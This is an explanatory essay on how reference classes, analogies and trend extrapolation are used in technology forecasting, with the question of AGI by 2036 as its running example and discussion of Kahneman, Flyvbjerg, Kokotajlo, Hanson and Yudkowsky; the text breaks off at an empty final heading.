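# Reference classes, analogies and trend extrapolation in forecasting transformative technology

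## What are the three tools, and how do they differ?

Technology forecasting means predicting when a new technology will arrive, how fast it will improve, and how large its effects will be. A forecaster might ask in which year a fusion plant will first sell electricity, what a solar panel will cost in 2035, or how many drivers will lose their jobs to self-driving lorries. Such questions are hardest to answer for transformative technologies, because there are so few past examples to learn from. A transformative technology is one that affects work and society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

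The candidate that forecasters argue about most is artificial general intelligence (AGI). In a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defines AGI as one or more programs that match any human at virtually every cognitive task and cost no more than paying a person to do the same work. Software that could do an accountant's whole job, but at fifty times an accountant's salary, would not qualify. Davidson wanted to know how probable AGI was by 2036, and whether it will exist by the end of that year is a convenient question for testing forecasting methods in general.

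Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-Informative Priors*, an explainer of Davidson's report, frames the question as a conditional probability, the chance of AGI by 2036 given that nobody has built it yet. That chance is one minus the probability that every year through 2036 passes without AGI. If, for illustration, the chance were 2% in each of the ten years from 2027 to 2036, the probability of no AGI in any of those years would be 0.98^10, or about 82%, leaving about an 18% chance of AGI by the deadline. At 10% a year, that chance would be about 65%. A forecaster using this method therefore needs a defensible yearly probability, and the past is the obvious place to look for one.

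A reference class is a set of past cases similar to the one being forecast. A forecaster counts how often an outcome occurred in the class, and that frequency is the outcome's base rate. The LessWrong wiki entry *Outside view* gives the example of estimating when a programming project will finish from how long similar projects took, rather than from a chart of tasks and expected completion times. If 30 of 40 earlier projects missed their deadlines, the base rate of lateness is 75%.

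An analogy is an inference from one or a few past cases that share some structure with the present one. For example, a forecaster might expect electric cars to spread no faster than charging points because petrol cars needed filling stations. Trend extrapolation extends a measured series into the future on the assumption that what drives it will persist. If battery prices have fallen by a tenth every year for twenty years, the forecaster projects the same rate of decline for another five.

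All three tools differ from a causal model, in which the forecast follows from the inputs, mechanisms and limits that determine the outcome. For example, an engineer can calculate the range of an electric aircraft from the energy in a kilogram of battery and the weight and drag of the airframe, without any history of electric aircraft. Open Philanthropy's summary of Davidson's report describes the equivalent for AGI, which is to estimate in detail what its development requires and then when developers will meet those requirements.

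### Exponential growth and S-curves

Forecasters often apply trend extrapolation to quantities that grow exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in each equal period of time. If such a quantity starts at N₀ and doubles every d years (its doubling time), its value after t years is N₀ × 2^(t/d). Forecasters can also calculate the doubling time from past data. If a measure rises from 100 to 800 in six years, it has doubled three times, so its doubling time is two years.

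On an ordinary graph, exponential growth looks nearly flat for a long time and then rises steeply. Forecasters therefore tend to plot it on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000). Exponential growth then appears as a straight line. Its slope gives the doubling time, and forecasters can extend the trend by extending the line.

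Extending a trend can mislead because growth that looks exponential may be the early part of an S-curve, which later slows and levels off. The table compares two imaginary technologies that both start at 1 and at first double about every two years. One keeps doubling. The other has a ceiling of 100, and its growth rate falls in proportion to the share of that ceiling it has reached (its value after t years is 100 / (1 + 99 × 2^(−t/2))).

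| Years elapsed | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 16 | 13.9 |
| 12 | 64 | 39.3 |
| 16 | 256 | 72.1 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 91.2 |

At year four the exponential and the S-curve differ by only 3%, which measurement error could easily hide. By year twenty, a forecaster who mistook the S-curve for an exponential is too high by a factor of eleven. They could not have detected the mistake from the early data alone. They would have needed some reason to expect a ceiling and a rough idea of its level.

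### What separates the tools

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) classes arguments from analogy, in general, as inductive, meaning that the evidence supports the conclusion only to some degree. Counting cases and extending trends are inductive in the same sense. If thirty of forty past projects ran late, the next may still finish on time, and prices that have fallen for twenty years may not fall in the next. With each tool, the forecaster expects some feature of the past to hold again. The tools differ in which feature that is and in how much evidence supports the expectation.

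| Tool | Cases used | Similarity required | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference class | Several to hundreds | The new case resembles the old ones about as closely as they resemble one another | A frequency |
| Analogy | One or a few | The relations match; the parts need not | A relation |
| Trend extrapolation | One series, measured repeatedly | The same drivers operate in the coming years as in the measured ones | A rate |

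The number of cases only loosely separates a reference class from an analogy. An article in McKinsey Quarterly on forecasting investments allows a reference class of anything from five cases to 500, and an analogy could also draw on five. Kokotajlo's essay *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) describes analogy as a reference class with lower standards, meaning fewer cases and weaker similarities. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, replying to the essay, proposed a sharper test. If the new case differs more from the members of the class than they differ from one another, the forecaster is drawing an analogy. His example of a proper reference class is predicting how late a person will buy this year's Christmas presents from how late the same person was in earlier years. Another commenter answered that this is a matter of degree, since even there somebody has to judge that this year belongs with the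 earlier ones. That is true, but the judgement is far easier for Christmas presents than for AGI, and Yudkowsky's test still gives forecasters a specific comparison to make.

The phrase "lower standards" also undersells analogy. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines it as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike. A charging point has little in common with a petrol pump, but in both cases a vehicle depends on a network that refuels it. One well-understood case can be enough to suggest such a dependence. It cannot supply a frequency, however, so any probability a forecaster attaches to a single analogy comes from another source.

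Trend extrapolation uses only one case, the technology itself, so forecasters avoid the awkward choice of comparable technologies but must choose which series to extend. Some of the support for the practice is a kind of base rate, since people who extend a twenty-year trend by five years often justify it by saying that trends that have lasted twenty years usually last another five.

The three tools give different kinds of answer to the 2036 question. A reference class of earlier technologies gives a probability. An analogy gives an expectation about how things will go, which depends heavily on the comparison chosen. Kokotajlo, for example, mentions being torn between thinking of AI as a technology and as a new intelligent species. A trend, such as the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, gives the date at which a measure will reach some level. The forecaster must then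 argue separately that this level amounts to AGI.

### Why "outside view" misleads

Forecasters often skip these distinctions and speak of "the outside view", a term that comes from psychology. Kahneman and Lovallo, in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), observed that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They take an inside view, which anchors forecasts on plans and scenarios and makes them too optimistic (the planning fallacy is the best-known form of this). The remedy was to take an outside view by setting aside the details of the case and looking at the statistics of similar ones. Flyvbjerg, who brought the method to large construction projects, still used the term that way in *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006), where taking an outside view means forecasting from a reference class.

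The meaning has since spread. The entry *Inside vs. outside view* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, records two further uses. Some people mean the difference between reasoning alone and taking account of what others believe, and some mean the difference between a first-person and a third-person perspective. Kokotajlo's essay goes much further. From memory of hundreds of conversations with dozens of people, Kokotajlo lists eight things that go by the name "outside view", and adds that there are probably more:

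- reference class forecasting;
- trend extrapolation;
- averaging the results of several methods, with weights picked by intuition;
- correcting for a suspected bias, one's own or other people's;
- deferring to a large group, such as surveyed experts or a market;
- distrusting a claim because it sounds weird;
- appealing to a prior (the probability held before a given piece of evidence comes in), even where the prior is only a hunch;
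- Ajeya Cotra's model of when transformative AI will arrive.

His companion list for "inside view" has seven entries, including Cotra's model, which is also on the "outside view" list. Trend extrapolation counts as inside view too if the speaker argues for extending that particular trend. Deferring to a crowd counts as outside view, while deferring to a few trusted people counts as inside view. People apply these labels so freely that a listener probably learns little from them.

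Kokotajlo objects that the term "outside view" is vague, but his more serious complaint is about evidence. Forecasting research supports the use of reference classes, and people who say "on the outside view, this seems unlikely" claim that support for whatever method they are using, which may be only a gut reaction against a strange idea. His other example is bias correction. The original research found that reference classes can correct a bias, but a forecaster who adds some years to his estimate because he suspects his colleagues are too excited about AI hasn't used a reference class. He has chosen the size of the correction by intuition, usually without asking which biases push the other way. Kokotajlo guesses that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involve a reference class, though some of his readers reported that people in their own circles nearly always make clear which method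 they mean.

He thinks each item on both lists has its place, including the distrust of weirdness, but he proposes that people stop saying "outside view" and "inside view" altogether and name the method instead. Others had already suggested milder changes. The LessWrong post *Model Combination and Adjustment* recommended saying "an outside view", so that nobody could pretend there was only one, and *Gears Level & Policy Level* suggested the two terms in its title as replacements.

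The replies to Kokotajlo's essay were mixed. One reviewer objected in a comment that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a word, because people often misuse "truth", "entropy" and "capitalism" too, and those words still refer to something real. He had often made better predictions by remembering to take what he called the outside view, and would have been content with advice to ask speakers what they mean by the term. Kokotajlo called that advice very sensible but stood by his stronger recommendation to abandon the term.

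A second reviewer agreed that the label had made some weak arguments look stronger than they were, but kept using it because the items on each list do have something in common. Those on the outside list rely on patterns in what usually happens, while those on the inside list rely on the mechanisms that would make something happen. The reviewer does not use the distinction to suggest that either side is better or has science behind it.

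Some years ago, people argued that human-level AI should arrive with human-level computing power, because AI had reached roughly the intelligence of an insect just as computers reached the power of an insect's brain. A defender of the broad use of "outside view" replied that Nick Bostrom, Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks had all made similar insect comparisons decades before, which suggests that the impression comes easily. This is a useful warning that the people making the argument had underrated. But the reference class has only three members, and another commenter thought Bostrom's remark was probably a quip. Calling this "the outside view" would give it the credibility of a method that people have tested on far larger and more uniform classes.

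The reviewers are right that patterns and mechanisms are different sources of evidence, and Kokotajlo is also right that the good record belongs to one way of using patterns. Kokotajlo's point matters more in practice for the 2036 question, because a reader told that AGI is unlikely "on the outside view" still has to ask whether that judgment rests on a count, a comparison, a trend or a feeling.

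Kokotajlo's essay opens with an unnamed person's remark that nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff (the rapid change that might follow AGI's arrival), so any attempt to understand one must rely on outside views. Kokotajlo thinks this is backwards, because a long record of past takeoffs is what would make a reference class useful. One reader defended the remark, arguing that without examples forecasters lack a good model even more than they lack a reference class. Kokotajlo answered that causal models often work in completely new cases, such as the first crewed Moon landing, which did not depend on data from earlier landings. However, the engineers of that programme could calculate from well-tested mechanics, while AI researchers have no comparably precise theory from which to calculate what AGI requires.

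## When does a reference class give a reliable forecast?

Reference class forecasting began as a way to correct predictable errors in experts' intuitions. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1977) distinguished singular information, about the case at hand, from distributional information, about the outcomes of similar cases. An editor forecasting the sales of a new novel has singular information about its author and plot, and distributional information about how other novels have sold. The two psychologists thought that neglecting distributional information was perhaps the biggest error in intuitive prediction.

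The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take or what it will cost, even after long experience of similar tasks running over. Wishful thinking explains some of it, but people often underestimate even when they are penalized for doing so. Kahneman and Tversky trace the error to thinking through a plan part by part. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. A builder who considers such problems one at a time may find none of them worrying, but if ten independent problems each have a 5% chance of delaying the building, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

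*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, by Kahneman and Lovallo, describes how Kahneman once made the mistake himself, on a team writing a school curriculum on decision making in Israel in the 1970s. After about a year, each member wrote down how much longer the project would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked a curriculum expert on the team how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He also rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on as planned and finished about eight years later.

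The expert had known these figures but hadn't applied them, and experiments found the same failure in students. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their honours theses. The students predicted an average of 33.9 days but took an average of 55.5. Even their worst-case forecasts averaged only 48.6 days. In a later experiment, recalling past assignments did little to make students' forecasts more realistic unless they also had to work out what those memories implied for the current assignment.

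### From a class to a forecast

Reference class forecasting makes that step explicit. In its simplest form, the forecaster:

1. chooses a reference class large enough to give reliable statistics, with cases similar enough to the new one for those statistics to be relevant;
2. finds the distribution of outcomes in the class, meaning the average and how widely the cases spread around it;
3. places the new case in that distribution.

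A forecaster who knows nothing else about the new case would place it at the average. Usually somebody does know something about it, and Kahneman and Tversky give a formula for how far that knowledge should move the forecast:

forecast = class mean + r × (case estimate − class mean)

Here r is the correlation between such estimates and the outcomes. It is 0 if past estimates were useless and 1 if they tracked the outcomes perfectly. Suppose that past projects of some type overran their budgets by 40% on average, that a planner expects the new project to overrun by 10%, and that r is 0.3. The forecast overrun is then 40 + 0.3 × (10 − 40) = 31%.

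If nobody has kept records of past estimates, the forecaster can estimate r roughly from how often an expert could tell which of two cases will turn out better. If the expert would be right about a proportion p of such pairs, r is roughly 2p − 1. An editor who could correctly rank 80% of pairs of manuscripts by future sales would have an r of about 0.6. An r of 0.3 corresponds to ranking 65% of pairs correctly, which is only modestly better than guessing. Kahneman and Tversky warn that experts may overrate their own r because they remember the occasions when a strong first impression proved right.

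The planner's estimate also narrows the range of likely outcomes only slightly. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for a single case is √(1 − r²) times as wide as the range for the class, where r is the correlation between estimates and outcomes. If r is 0.3, the range shrinks by only 5%. People who rely on intuition give much narrower ranges. When they state a range that they are 98% sure contains the true value, the value typically falls outside it more than a quarter of the time.

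The 31% also depends on an assumption that real planners often violate. The formula treats an estimate of 10% as a sign that this project is unusually promising. That is reasonable if planners' estimates for the whole class average about 40%, as the outcomes do. But suppose planners routinely expect overruns of about 10%. This planner's figure is then perfectly ordinary and gives no reason to expect a better result than usual, so the forecast should be 40%. A more general version of the formula covers both situations:

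forecast = class mean + b × (case estimate − average of such estimates)

Here b is r multiplied by the ratio of the spread of outcomes to the spread of estimates. Kahneman and Tversky designed their simpler formula for forecasts that are too extreme, such as an editor's high expectations for a manuscript he loves. The general version is needed when a profession's forecasts always err in the same direction.

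Both versions usually produce forecasts close to the class average, so they will almost never predict an outcome outside the range of past cases. Kahneman and Tversky accept this, arguing that a fallible forecaster who tries to pick out the few exceptional cases will also label many ordinary ones exceptional. This is a good argument for a publisher who has hundreds of manuscripts and cares about average accuracy. It is weaker for a government preparing for a transformative technology, because such a technology would be exceptional by definition and failing to foresee it might do far more harm than a false alarm.

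### How the method has performed

Kahneman and Tversky presented their procedure as a suggestion that nobody had yet evaluated systematically. Flyvbjerg later made an evaluation possible by comparing the budgets of large projects with their final costs. In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 61 articles on the method and collected average overruns, largely from Flyvbjerg's work with co-authors. Costs exceeded budgets by an average of 40% for rail projects, 73% for information technology, 96% for dams and 157% for Olympic Games.

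Flyvbjerg uses the distribution of past cost overruns to calculate an uplift, a percentage that planners add to a budget according to how much risk the client will accept. For a rail project, adding 40% leaves an even chance of an overrun, and adding 68% reduces the chance to 10%. A client who wants only a 10% risk of overrun on a £1 billion railway must therefore budget £1.68 billion, which few funders will readily accept.

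Large overruns show that planners' forecasts need some correction, but researchers can only tell whether reference class forecasting works by comparing it with other methods. In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared it with the two most common alternatives. One was Monte Carlo simulation, which runs through a plan many times with randomly varied costs and durations. The other was earned value management, which projects the final cost and finishing date from the progress and spending so far. Reference class forecasting gave the best forecasts of both cost and time.

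This evidence came from a single construction project, as Cantarelli and colleagues point out. The researchers who studied that project tried four reference classes, ranging from construction projects in general to the finishing of offices. Reference class forecasting beat its rivals only when the projects in the class were similar enough to the new one. A follow-up by the same researchers on 23 completed projects ranked the methods in the same order.

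The advantage also depends on how much the forecaster knows about the case. Bayram and Al-Jibouri, whose work Cantarelli and colleagues summarise, tested the method on 420 completed public buildings in Turkey. Reference classes gave the most accurate forecasts before the design stage. Once designers had produced detailed plans, a linear regression and another statistical model were more accurate. This fits the correction formula, because a detailed design should raise r, which gives the case estimate more weight.

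All these tests used hindcasting, in which researchers forecast past outcomes using only data available beforehand. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) looked instead at budgets that governments had relied on. Britain made reference class forecasting compulsory for large public projects in 2003. Across 39 British transport projects approved after that, the average overrun was 5%. An earlier review for the Treasury had found an average of 38% across 50 large public projects.

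Construction might have become more predictable anyway, so Park also examined 68 American transport projects whose budgets were set using Monte Carlo simulation. The British budgets were meant to give each project a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% did. The American budgets were meant to give a 70% chance, but only 53% did.

These results are encouraging, but they probably overstate what the method achieved. The British "before" figure comes from a different and broader set of projects. Park included only completed projects, which leaves out many of the worst, and measured overruns only from when the design was complete, although much of the increase comes earlier. When she compared only road projects and adjusted for the two countries' different targets, the difference in average overrun was not statistically significant.

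Treating a budget as a forecast also causes problems. Managers tend to spend extra money when they have it, so a generous budget can prove accurate partly because it is generous. Sponsors who know that officials will add an uplift can submit a lower figure to begin with.

Even after the reform, British results varied widely, from 58% under budget to 176% over, with a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points. The budgets were nearly right on average, but they gave a minister only a rough idea of the final cost of a particular road.

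Other studies were less favourable to reference class forecasting. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a long case study of a Danish megaproject in which the method did not improve the cost estimates. They also describe an Icelandic study that found no urgent need for the method because existing forecasts were already fairly accurate. A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that reference class forecasts would have stopped some bad dams, but also some whose benefits exceeded their costs.

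### Why it works for construction

Construction suits reference class forecasting because thousands of finished projects have both a budget and a final cost on record. Difficult ground, late deliveries and changes of plan affect nearly all of them, so the distribution of past results already includes problems that a new project's planner has not thought of. Planners also tend to err in the same direction, so a single adjustment improves most of their forecasts.

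Researchers disagree about why planners underestimate. Flyvbjerg blames optimism, deliberate understatement by sponsors who want approval, and the belief that one's own project is unique. Critics cited by Cantarelli and colleagues put more weight on complexity and honest error, and note that estimators can also be too pessimistic.

The cause of a cost underestimate affects whether a reference class can correct it. Flyvbjerg expected little from reference classes when sponsors understate costs on purpose. Kahneman told Park that reference classes should help even then, as long as independent agencies do the checking, because the forecast comes from past results rather than from the sponsor. The British figures give Kahneman's view some support. In either case, an uplift works only while the mix of causes stays roughly the same from one set of projects to the next.

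Stuart Armstrong (2017) argues more generally, in *The Outside View isn't magic*, that past cases help a forecaster mainly by exposing an incomplete model or a human bias. A planner's model is incomplete if it leaves out something that affects the outcome, such as the number of contractors. A statistical comparison with similar projects would reveal the gap, and people who face the same situation regularly tend to fill it. With a bias, people keep making the same error even when they have plenty of data. Telling them about the planning fallacy, for instance, doesn't seem to cure it.

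A reference class becomes less useful as the forecaster's model improves. Armstrong's example is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If a minister rewards schools for higher test scores, scores may rise while children learn no more than before. Knowing only that many such schemes had failed would give a forecaster a useful base rate, but a forecaster who knows that schools can raise scores without teaching better can also say when the law will not apply. For example, a central bank can aim for higher GDP because no single shoe factory gains anything by distorting the national figure. Once a model explains the data that well, Armstrong sees no further need for the outside view.

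Armstrong is more sceptical of patterns that span very different events. The economist Robin Hanson placed the growth of the human brain, hunting, farming and industry on one trend, which leads to computer copies of human minds. Armstrong objects that this trend has very few data points, and that each event has its own local explanation, which makes a common cause unlikely. A reader replied that Armstrong had given no strong reasons for ruling out a common cause, since changes in how innovations spread might have caused several of these transitions. The reader may be right, but a forecaster would need evidence of that shared cause before treating the transitions as one class.

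Armstrong thinks that lessons about human bias can hold across eras, because the people making the forecasts are similar even when the events are not. For most of history, doctors were educated and confident but useless, so he concludes that confidence and education alone should not persuade anyone today. He also thinks Hanson and the futurist Ray Kurzweil are right that change can come faster than some people expect.

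### What a new technology would need

When forecasting a new technology, people can count how often an outcome occurred among earlier technologies, or they can measure how wrong earlier forecasts were.

When a product is too novel for its costs to be compared directly with those of other products, Kahneman and Tversky suggest comparing budget overruns instead. A new aircraft and a new drug have very different costs, but the percentages by which they exceed their budgets may be comparable, because both depend on how realistic the planners were. Cantarelli and colleagues report a similar approach to estimating the cost of fusion power plants. Because no fusion plant exists, Brown, Lux and Cowan argue for comparing fusion plants with other projects of similar novelty and complexity.

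Both ways require a set of past cases with known outcomes, including failures. If the curriculum expert had remembered only the teams that finished, he would have missed the 40% chance of never finishing. Likewise, a reference class drawn only from successful inventions will make a technology's arrival look more certain, and probably quicker, than it is.

The same forces must also act on the new case as on the old ones. Whether they do is partly a judgement about which similarities matter, and forecasters disagree about this even for railways. *Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define "Similar"* (2026), a researcher's blog post, reports that regrouping American transit projects by features such as track length and number of stations changed the recommended uplifts.

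Finally, a forecaster who wants to correct other people's predictions needs to know which way they usually err, and by how much. Weather forecasters learn this about themselves because they repeatedly face similar conditions and see the result the next day. Kahneman and Tversky noted that weather forecasters' stated ranges for the next day's temperature were about as reliable as the forecasters claimed.

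The table applies these conditions to three forecasts.

| Condition | Cost of a new railway | Cost of the first fusion plant | AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases with known outcomes | Many | None of the same kind, but many other complex plants | None of the same kind; other technologies are possible substitutes |
| Same forces at work | Mostly | In the construction, less so in the fusion equipment | Disputed |
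| Known direction of error | Costs usually too low | Costs probably too low | Not established |

Within engineering, the evidence for reference class forecasting comes mostly from projects like railways. A 2017 review, listed by Cantarelli and colleagues, found no statistically validated research on its effectiveness outside engineering. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an example of a question with little or no information about outcomes in similar cases, so an expert must rely on the details of the case. Forecasting the date of AGI looks more like forecasting that cure than forecasting the cost of a railway.

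Measuring forecasters' errors does not easily solve the problem. As long as AGI does not exist, every AGI prediction whose date has passed was too early, and predictions with later dates cannot be checked yet. A sample of old predictions would therefore suggest that forecasters are too optimistic even if, on average, they were not. Forecasters could instead measure errors in predictions of narrower tasks that AI systems have since mastered, but they would then need a reason to think that people make similar errors about AGI.

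## Which past cases resemble a technology that has never existed?

A forecaster who wants a base rate for AGI must first decide which past cases to count. This is difficult because a case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the data don't determine which to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) specify that the problem arises when a case belongs to two classes, neither class contains the other, and the outcome is more frequent in one of them.

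Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, describes an American court case that raised this problem. Officers at New York's JFK airport had caught Charles Shonubi with 427.7 grams of heroin, and his sentence depended on how much he had carried on that trip and seven earlier ones. The court first multiplied 427.7 by eight, in effect using a class that contained only Shonubi, but that judgment was overturned for lack of "specific evidence". The next estimate used the amounts that 117 Nigerian smugglers had been carrying when officers caught them at JFK over the same period. But Shonubi also belonged to other classes that would each have given a different total, such as all smugglers at JFK, Nigerian smugglers at any airport, and New York toll collectors, since that was his day job.

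The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed in 1949 that people use the narrowest reference class for which they can compile reliable statistics. Narrowness and reliability conflict, because each property a forecaster requires makes the remaining cases more like the new technology but leaves fewer of them. If 30% of 400 past cases had some outcome, the 95% margin of error is about five percentage points either way, but with only ten cases it is nearly thirty.

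Alan Hájek later pointed out that forecasters often can't rank classes by narrowness. Men over 80 kilograms and men with dark hair are both narrower classes than men, but neither is narrower than the other. When two such classes give different probabilities, Reichenbach advised gathering data on cases that belong to both. Wesley Salmon suggested dividing a class only by properties that change the probability of the outcome, which would exclude hair colour from most forecasts. Both suggestions are sensible, but a forecaster needs many cases to follow either.

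Narrowing a reference class to the most relevant cases can quickly leave very few. In *Multitudinous outside views*, the forecaster David Manheim (2020) estimates how long Kim Jong-un will live by considering North Korean men, whose life expectancy is 68, and Kim's brother, father and grandfather, who died at 46, 70 and 82. Dictators of small countries seem more relevant. Dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi died after giving up his weapons programme seem more relevant still, but Kim is the only one.

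The problem shrinks when people make many predictions of the same kind. Suppose one hospital model gives 500 patients a 20% chance of readmission each, and another gives them 40%. Roth and Tolbert would treat those patients as a new reference class, count how many return, and correct whichever model was wrong. Repeating this leaves few large disagreements between the models. AGI will arrive only once, if at all, so forecasters have no group of disputed cases on which to test one reference class against another.

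### Jumps in the growth rate

Robin Hanson counts past jumps in the rate of growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he divides history into eras, each with a steady doubling time. He measures growth in the hunting, farming and industrial eras by estimates of world output, which for the distant past come from population figures. For the time before humans, he uses the size of the largest animal brains.

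| What grew | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | – |
| Hunters' output | 230,000 years | about 148-fold |
| Farmers' output | 860 years | about 267-fold |
| Industrial output | about 15 years | about 57-fold |

Dividing the present doubling time of 15 years by these ratios gives a naive forecast for the next era. A 57-fold speed-up would shorten it to about 96 days, and a 267-fold speed-up to about 20 days. Hanson himself forecasts one to two weeks, because he prefers a different model of the transition between eras.

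The doubling times in the table come from simply adding the eras together, as if each new economy grew beside the old one without affecting it. Hanson's preferred model combines old output x and new output y like this:

total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is the simple sum. A higher a makes the changeover sharper. In the best fit, a is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, but only 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. On that estimate, the industrial revolution is so gradual that the new economy would not overtake the old until about 2020. The 15-year doubling time would then be a temporary mixture of old and new, and the industrial era's own doubling time would be 6.3 years.

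Starting from 6.3 years shortens the forecast by a factor of 2.4. It also raises the most recent speed-up from 57-fold to about 144-fold, which removes the slowest of the naive forecasts. Dividing 6.3 years by the three revised ratios gives forecasts of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks.

Hanson calls this a remarkably precise estimate, but the precision depends on his choice of model. The simple sum fits the past almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, but it needs an extra era with a doubling time of 58 years to fit the gradual industrial revolution. Growth speeds up only about 15-fold going into that era and about 4-fold coming out of it. If the next jump resembled one of those, output would double every one to four years. The same history therefore supports forecasts from nine days to four years. Hanson's published figures have varied within that range. *Long-Run Growth Trends*,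 from June 1998, gave a doubling time between one month and four years.

The forecast also depends on which past cases are included. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson adds an earlier era in which genomes doubled about every half billion years. The doubling time shortened only about 15-fold from genomes to brains, and shortening today's 15-year doubling time by the same factor would bring it to about a year. Hanson admits in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on the animal, foraging and early farming eras are "pretty poor".

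For the 2036 question, a forecaster needs a date as well as a speed. Hanson gets a date by assuming that the present era will last for as many doublings of output as some earlier era did. With the simple sum, the next jump comes in 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162, depending on which earlier era he uses. No jump came in 1963, and of the three remaining dates only 2032 falls before the end of 2036. His preferred model gives 1976, 1996 and 2072, and only 2072 is still ahead. A forecaster could therefore report a one in three chance of a jump by the end of 2036 using the simple sum, or zero using the preferred model.

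Hanson also tested both models by fitting them to data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it put the industrial transition at about 2060 instead of 2020. He concludes that these models estimate growth rates better than dates, which makes them less useful for questions about a particular year, such as 2036.

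Even a correct date would be a forecast about growth rather than AGI. Hanson connects the two in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum. He argues that improving one small sector could not speed up the whole economy that much, but that machines able to replace human labour might, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. This causal argument does not depend on counting past jumps.

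### Failed prophecies and the origin of life

Others put AGI in a very different reference class. Yudkowsky (2010) recounts in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* that a LessWrong contributor called taw wanted to dismiss the "Singularity", roughly the idea that AI will improve itself explosively. Taw argued that it belonged with beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, which had allegedly never come true.

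Even if that record is right, zero successes do not imply zero probability. If 5% of such beliefs were true, a list of 50 independent ones would still contain no successes about 8% of the time. The record is also a count of beliefs, not events. Farming and industry did bring a new world, but they barely appear in a list of prophecies because they came with little warning. The failed prophecies are therefore a good reason to distrust people who announce a new world, but a poor guide to how often one arrives.

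Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a reference class for self-improving AI, he would choose two earlier changes in what does the optimising, or searching for better designs. The first was the origin of life, which started natural selection, and the second was when human designers began to do what only evolution had done before. In Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, which collects their 2008 blog exchange, he argues that the origin of life was such a break because it allowed improvements to accumulate. A star that burned longer did not make later stars burn longer, but once molecules copied themselves with occasional errors, the better copiers multiplied. In his view, an observer who had seen only stars and planets would have thought the idea of a squirrel insane.

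He concluded that people who expect things to go on much as before will look far too conservative. But a forecaster cannot work out from two cases with no common timescale whether the next change will come in 2036 or 2336.

Yudkowsky calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" and dislikes it even when he takes part. Once the outcome is known, people can say which past case AI resembled, but that doesn't help anyone choose a case beforehand. If one AI system suddenly overtakes the world, they can say AI resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy accelerates, they can say it resembled farming, and if nothing happens, they can say it resembled the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel.

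### Draws from one barrel

Yudkowsky's (2005) deeper objection is that reference class forecasting does not apply here at all. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, he told Hanson that the method needs data close to independent and identically distributed, meaning that the cases should come from the same process and not affect one another. He concluded that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive.

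In 2010 he compared a sound reference class to repeated draws from one barrel. A student's record of finishing homework later than predicted fits this description well, because much the same habits produced every case. Hanson's jumps don't fit it, because they are few, as Armstrong objected, and were not independent, since farming needed humans and industry needed farmers. The quantity that was doubling also changed, from brain size to economic output.

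A new case fails Yudkowsky's test if it differs from the old ones more than they differ from one another. The test is of limited help here because Hanson's cases are so unlike one another that AGI might pass. Using them as a reference class therefore depends on the jumps having a common cause, which Armstrong thought unlikely. Hanson suggests two possible causes. A faster kind of growth may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, or a larger economy may have more chances to discover one. He offers these as interpretations and does not test them.

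Yudkowsky also complained in 2005 that people choose a class after deciding what answer they want. Hanson had proposed collecting predictions of supposedly unprecedented events, then checking how many came true and how soon. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson already had a good idea of what he would find. Nobody keeps a list of such predictions, so whoever collected them would have to judge which ones belonged, and would more easily remember examples that suited their thesis. Yudkowsky asked why the class shouldn't be all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. Kahneman's curriculum team couldn't choose a class to suit its preferred answer, because the class was obvious and a colleague already knew the results.

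Hanson thought this standard too strict, since people can bias any kind of analysis and can learn from cases that are far from identical. The British transport budgets give his view some support, because road and railway projects aren't identical either. But AGI forecasters have no equivalent of the dozens of final project costs that transport planners can compare with their forecasts.

Hanson himself said in the 2008 debate that there was between a quarter and a half chance that his series would not continue roughly as before.

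### How well grounded are the abstractions?

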